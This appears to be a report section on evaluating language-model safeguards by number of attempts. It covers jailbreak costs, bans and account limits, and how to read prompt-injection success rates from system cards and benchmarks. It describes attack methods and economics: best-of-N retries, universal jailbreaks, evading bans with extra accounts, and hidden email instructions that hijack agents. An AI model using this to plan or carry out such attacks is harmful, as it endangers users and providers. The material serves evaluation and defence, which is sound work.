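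| | Gemma-2-2B, standard | Gemma-2-2B, with resets | Llama-3-8B, standard | Llama-3-8B, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, temperature 0 | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| One response, temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| At least one of ten, temperature 1 | Over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |

(The paper's abstract gives 6.1 percent as the starting figure for Llama, but its results table does not support this.)

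A single response from a model with resets was safer than the better of two responses from a standard model. Resets also helped against attacks. An attack designed to prevent resets succeeded on 21 percent of prompts against Llama with resets, compared with 73 percent against standard Llama. The strongest attack tested still succeeded on 37 percent of prompts against Llama with resets and 60 percent against Gemma with resets.

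Ten samples are too few to support Zhang, Chi and colleagues' claim that the models with resets are "asymptotically" safer. If resets only make p about five times smaller, as the Llama figures for single responses suggest, an attacker can offset this with about five times as many attempts. The same classifier helped select the training examples and labeled the test responses, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy it.

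When a language model backtracks, it returns to the beginning of its response, normally only once, and samples again, whereas Floyd's interpreter goes back to its last choice. The model keeps the rejected text in its context, which may help it write a safer answer. Its test for harmful text is unreliable because the same model that wrote the text has to detect it.

Later methods can undo part of a response instead of restarting it. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that restarting is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is toxic. Its method, BSAFE, can return to any point in the response and replace only the bad part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then specify how far to go back. The 2026 paper also reports that a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data did significantly worse than a standard model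 on a benchmark of ordinary conversations.

### What attempts cost

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that a best-of-N attack on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request cost about $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests. The $9 probably covers all 159 requests, because if it covered only one, each attempt would have cost 9 cents, far too much for a short exchange with GPT-4o. On that reading, 100 attempts at one request cost about 6 cents, and $1,000 would have bought about 1.8 million attempts, so price alone did little to limit N.

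The hardest requests cost much more to break. By the same figures, the first 100 attempts per request cost about 11 cents for each request broken. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts per request cost another $779 and broke about 23 more requests, or about $34 each. These figures include the cost of the judge, which was 95 percent of the total for the cheapest models, so recognizing a success can cost an attacker more than the attempts.

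Many attackers would prefer a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in an area, such as chemical weapons. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding one by trying random combinations of known techniques. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of requests. Their hypothetical attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests it on about 100 only if at least four of the eight succeed.

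| Model | Estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak, by area |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206, but none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581, but none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, so over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, so over $14,200 |

The report's headline figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are lower because they are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, including near-duplicates.

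The $14,200 comes from the rule of three, so it partly reflects how many combinations the researchers tried. If they had tried twice as many without a success, the figure would have doubled. Their formula gives an average cost, but Timm and colleagues say they are 95 percent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding after spending $1,420 or less. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

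The biology results are particularly uncertain because the automated judge missed a third of the harmful biology answers. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, since experts found ten biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 that met the threshold, but the evaluation may still have left out some effective jailbreaks.

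### Expert hours as a measure

Evaluators can also measure how long a skilled person takes to find a universal jailbreak. This measure includes adaptive attacks, which a count of random attempts leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

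Jailbreak times also vary by type of harm within a single system. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. An evaluator therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of harm.

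A single search time is very noisy. Suppose that success is equally likely in every minute of work and that two systems have the same average search time. One particular system would still take at least five times as long as the other in about one comparison out of six, and at least 40 times as long in about 2 percent of comparisons. The difference between 10 minutes and seven hours is therefore probably real, but smaller differences may be due to chance. Search time also depends on the expert's skill and tools. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work.

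### Rate limits, bans and repeated requests

A rate limit delays an attacker without reducing the total number of attempts. At 20 requests a day, 100 attempts take five days. The delay helps mainly if it gives the provider time to notice the attack and close the account.

A provider can ban users after a set number of filter rejections, but rejections accumulate slowly. In the worked example, the filter rejects 11.3 percent of drafts on the harmful request, so an attacker gets ten rejections in about 88 drafts. By then, the attacker has had more than a one-in-three chance of success. Banning after far fewer rejections would catch too many ordinary users, who get ten rejections in about 500 drafts.

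Comparing requests gives the provider better evidence of an attack, even if each request looks harmless, because few ordinary users send dozens of versions of the same question with different spelling. If the provider closes an account after 20 such attempts, the attacker has about an 11 percent chance of success with that account.

With ten accounts the chance is 68 percent, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that bans are weak for now because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply, and he proposed a minimum deposit for each account. In this example an attacker would need about nine accounts on average, so a $100 deposit that the provider keeps after a ban would raise the expected cost to more than $900.

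These numbers are only illustrations. The GovAI report notes that current evaluations mostly test safeguards in the model and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. To measure the effect of bans, an evaluator can leave them on during each attack campaign and count replacement accounts as part of the same campaign.

### Choosing N when attempts are limited

A cap on attempts justifies a smaller N only if it limits everyone who could cause the harm in question.

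| Situation | Attempt budget |
|---|---|
| A vetted user with one account and a cap that covers every product | The cap |
| An attacker who can open more accounts | The cap times the number of accounts the attacker can afford |
| Many attackers who share what they find | The total number of attempts by all of them |
| A model with downloadable weights | As many runs as the attacker's computers allow, without the provider's filters |
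| Harm from ordinary use | All responses during the period |

Even an enforced cap on attempts may not be enough. At the released failure rate of 0.56 percent, ten attempts give the attacker a 5.5 percent chance of success, so keeping that chance below 1 percent would allow only one attempt. The cap also applies only to one provider's models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others.

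Caps and bans do not apply to a model that people run on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that cheap techniques can remove such a model's trained refusals, that users can disable additional monitoring, and that the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Evaluators should test open-weight models without external safeguards and with a large N.

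Per-user limits also don't prevent failures in ordinary use. If a million people each ask ten questions a day, nobody exceeds a cap of ten, but the system still produces 10 million responses a day.

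## Reading published results that count attempts

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. An email might contain a hidden instruction to forward a month of private messages, and the agent reads it when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. One attempt is one episode in which the agent encounters the attack. Several organizations have published success rates for these attacks by number of attempts, and the figures are easy to misread.

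### What 25 attempts added

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran an early experiment of this kind on an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes attacks intended to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25 attempts.

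To judge such a pair of numbers, it helps to know what repetition could have done. If the average success rate per attempt is a, and attempts at the same case are independent, then

a ≤ ASR@N ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ.

The lower limit applies when each case either always breaks or never does, so repeated attempts break no additional cases. The upper limit, which is the usual formula for a single request, applies when every case is equally easy to break.

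For CAISI's experiment, the limits at 25 attempts are 57 percent and almost 100 percent. The measured 80 percent is slightly below the 81.5 percent that two attempts would achieve if all cases were equally easy to break. Some cases must therefore have been very hard to break, while many others broke on the first attempt.

The average also combines harms of very different severity. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. CAISI found that downloading and running a malicious script had both a high success rate and serious consequences, but the 57 percent average does not show this.

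Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model on one set of user tasks, then tested them on another. The success rate of the strongest attack rose from 11 to 81 percent.

### Anthropic's figures by number of attempts

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model, and recent cards give injection results for several numbers of attempts. The 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports success rates of 0.1 percent for one attempt, 0.7 percent for ten and 1.0 percent for fifteen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, describes its injection results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5. Anthropic announced another newer model, Fable 5.2, in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

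The security company Gray Swan measured the Fable 5.1 figures with its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models. The attacks cover coding, tool use, and computer use through a graphical interface.

The table compares several published series with the upper limit from the formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the figures for the first Opus 5 test and for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

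| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Upper limit if every case is equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Opus 5, earlier set of 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, earlier set of 28 scenarios | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Almost 100% |
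| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |

The Opus 4.5 series stays close to the limit up to ten attempts and then falls far below it. We should expect this if p differs between cases. For example, suppose that 63 percent of cases break on 7.5 percent of attempts and the other 37 percent never break. The average is then 4.7 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred, almost exactly as measured.

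But 100 attempts can't distinguish an unbreakable case from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts, so 63 percent may not be a ceiling.

The low percentages for Fable 5.1 are based on very few successes. Anthropic reports four successful attacks in the 5,471 episodes that Fable 5.1 handled itself, and one in the 1,653 episodes where a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the episodes were independent, five successes in 7,124 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 0.16 percent. Anthropic concludes that these fallbacks do not make the system less robust on this benchmark, but for Fable 5.1 the comparison depends on a single success among the fallback episodes.

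The card also gives Fable 5 a success rate of 0.6 percent for one attempt, but 1.13 percent for episodes with a fallback and 1.43 percent for those without. An ordinary average of 1.13 and 1.43 cannot be 0.6, so the two calculations must weight or select the episodes differently.

### One model, several success rates

Between July and September 2026, the measured attack success rate against Opus 5 at 15 attempts rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the later test included fallbacks to Opus 4.8, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 became less safe. On the same set of attacks, the rate fell from 4.8 percent for Opus 5 to 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1's rate with the earlier 2.0 percent would understate the improvement.

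A stronger attacker changes the result much more. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade without further training on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows Anthropic's results for models that reason before acting. Probes are filters that inspect what the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

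| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

On the fixed benchmark, 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. Shade succeeded on 9.26 percent of single attempts, about thirty times as often. Each figure is correct for the attacker it measures. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also describes the Shade test as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

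The comparison also depends on the unit, attempts or scenarios. Fable 5.1 is 3.5 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 by attempts, but the two are nearly equal by scenarios, with 31 and 27 vulnerable. Probes defend Fable 5.1 much better against an attacker with one attempt than against one with 200, since they prevent 78 percent of the successful attempts but protect only 13 of the 31 vulnerable scenarios.

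Two results from the Opus 5 card show why readers need success rates by both attempt and scenario. In a test with 14 computer-use scenarios and 200 attempts at each, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5. All of these roughly 15 successes were in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was therefore about 7.5 percent. A developer who saw only the average would not know to investigate that scenario.

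The other result comes from 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, the attacks broke 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 9 against Sonnet 5, both with thinking enabled. In the broken scenarios, about 44 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 13 percent against Sonnet 5. Opus 5's weaknesses were therefore much easier to exploit repeatedly, although the number of broken scenarios was almost the same.

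Small test sets also limit the precision of scenario counts. The 78.6 percent that VentureBeat gives for Opus 4.6 equals 11 of 14 scenarios, and the 57.1 percent with safeguards equals 8 of 14. If the set had 14 scenarios, the safeguards reduced the count by three, and a 95 percent interval for the first figure runs from about 49 to 95 percent.

Settings can change a result without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had actually used thinking, because the default behavior of Anthropic's interface had changed. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 *with* thinking also rose, from 0.56 percent in the July card to 2.68 percent in the later one, and the labeling error doesn't explain that. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 are a likely reason, since the later test included them and Shade had succeeded on 7.03 percent of attempts against that model. The corresponding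 figures for Sonnet 5 hardly changed, which is some evidence that the attacker was the same.

### When the published rate is zero

Anthropic also ran the browser test with "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates this result.

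By the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent on the share of similar scenarios that ten attempts would break. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit per attempt would be about 0.23 percent. The ten attempts at a scenario are probably correlated, so the limit for scenarios is safer to use.

These limits cover only attacks like the ones tested. Anthropic says the browser attacks came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7. They still worked on newer models without safeguards, but an attacker who designed new ones to get past auto mode might do better. Auto mode also accounts for most of the protection. It cut the number of scenarios broken from 81 to one for Opus 4.8 and from 11 to none for Opus 5, both with thinking. A difference of one scenario is too small to show which model is safer with auto mode on.

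Even a low rate can matter because prompt injection scales. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. The number of attempts is then the number of agents that read the message, and no user needs to receive it twice. At 0.07 percent per attempt, a malicious web page read by 10,000 agents would hijack about seven of them. Anthropic's argument that repetition raises the risk of detection is stronger for an attack on one company than for an attack spread over thousands of unrelated users.

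### Comparing developers

OpenAI also publishes injection results, but its best-known figures have a different form. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99 percent robust against direct injection and 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in outside material. If the second figure means that 2.87 percent of single attempts succeed, the success rate at 15 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87 to 35 percent, so a reader cannot rank GPT-6 Sol against a model with a published 15-attempt result.

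High scores may also mean that a test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, which means they score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that those tests miss. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because it was also saturated.

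For Google and Meta, the most comparable figures come from the Gray Swan benchmark as published by Anthropic. Meta's Muse Spark had an attack success rate of 16.5 percent at 15 attempts on the earlier set of attacks, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 9.2 percent on the larger set. These rates don't show that Gemini is safer than Muse Spark, since Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two sets. In an article about the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer to separate its injection results by type of environment.

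In this benchmark, Gray Swan tested Claude models without their injection filters and other companies' models through public services that may include such filters, which could favor those companies. But models targeted in the original competitions tend to do worse, because people designed the attacks for them. Anthropic marked the July result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason, and its later card leaves out all such models.

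The gap between two models also depends on the number of attempts. On the July set, a single attempt was about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT 5.6 Sol as against Opus 5 (3.1 and 0.2 percent). With 15 attempts, success was 10 times as likely. Anyone who quotes only the ratio should state the number of attempts.

### A competition in which every model failed

*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for the most robust model to 8.5 percent for the least robust.

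"Every model was broken" is true, and it disproves any claim that one of these models was immune. But it leaves out that attack success rates differed by a factor of 17 across the 13 models. There were also so many attempts that this result was almost certain in advance. If the attempts were split evenly, each model would have faced about 21,000, and even the most robust would have failed about 100 times. A model 35 times more robust than that, failing once in 7,000 attempts, would still have had a 95 percent chance of being broken.

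The success rates contain more information, but they are not simple estimates of p, because people in a competition choose what to try. Someone who resubmits a working attack raises the success rate, while someone who explores unusual ideas lowers it. Skilled participants may also concentrate on certain models. The rates therefore describe what these participants achieved under these rules. A determined attacker with one good method could have a much higher chance of success on each attempt.

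Unlike random sampling, the competition provides attacks that creative people invented and that other researchers can reuse. Gray Swan's later benchmark applies the same set of attacks to every model, which makes the comparison fairer, but the attacks become dated as developers learn to block them.

### What to report

Official advice on repeated attempts is still fairly general. CAISI recommends adapting attacks to each new system, examining results for each task, and testing with multiple attempts wherever an attacker could easily repeat an attack. It does not set a number of attempts or a passing score. A report can follow this advice and still omit information readers need, so evaluators should include the following, and readers should look for it.

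1. The unit. "9.26 percent of attempts" and "31 of 40 scenarios" describe the same test of Fable 5.1. Reports should give both and explain any weighting.

2. The attempt budget. One attempt and the largest number tested are the minimum, and a few values in between show how quickly success grows. The report should also explain whose attempts these represent, such as one attacker's retries or one message that reaches many agents.

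3. The source of variation. The report should state whether fifteen attempts were the same attack sent fifteen times, fifteen random alterations of it, or fifteen different attacks.

4. The judge. A program that checks whether the agent actually sent the money or deleted the file is usually more reliable than a model's opinion of the transcript. If the judge can make mistakes, its error rates belong next to the result.

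5. The safeguards and settings. Readers need results with and without filters, the exact model version, and whether thinking was on. If another model sometimes answers instead, the report should state how often.

6. The results per request. A table with the number of successes in each scenario reveals whether the failures come from one weakness or many. It should also show how serious each failure would be.

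7. The uncertainty. The number of successes and the number of runs let readers calculate an interval. If there were no successes, the report should give the upper limit, based on scenarios as well as attempts.

8. The attacker's ability to adapt. An attacker may have trained on the scenarios, on earlier models, on the tested model or on its safeguards. The report should specify which, along with how much time and computing power the attacker had.
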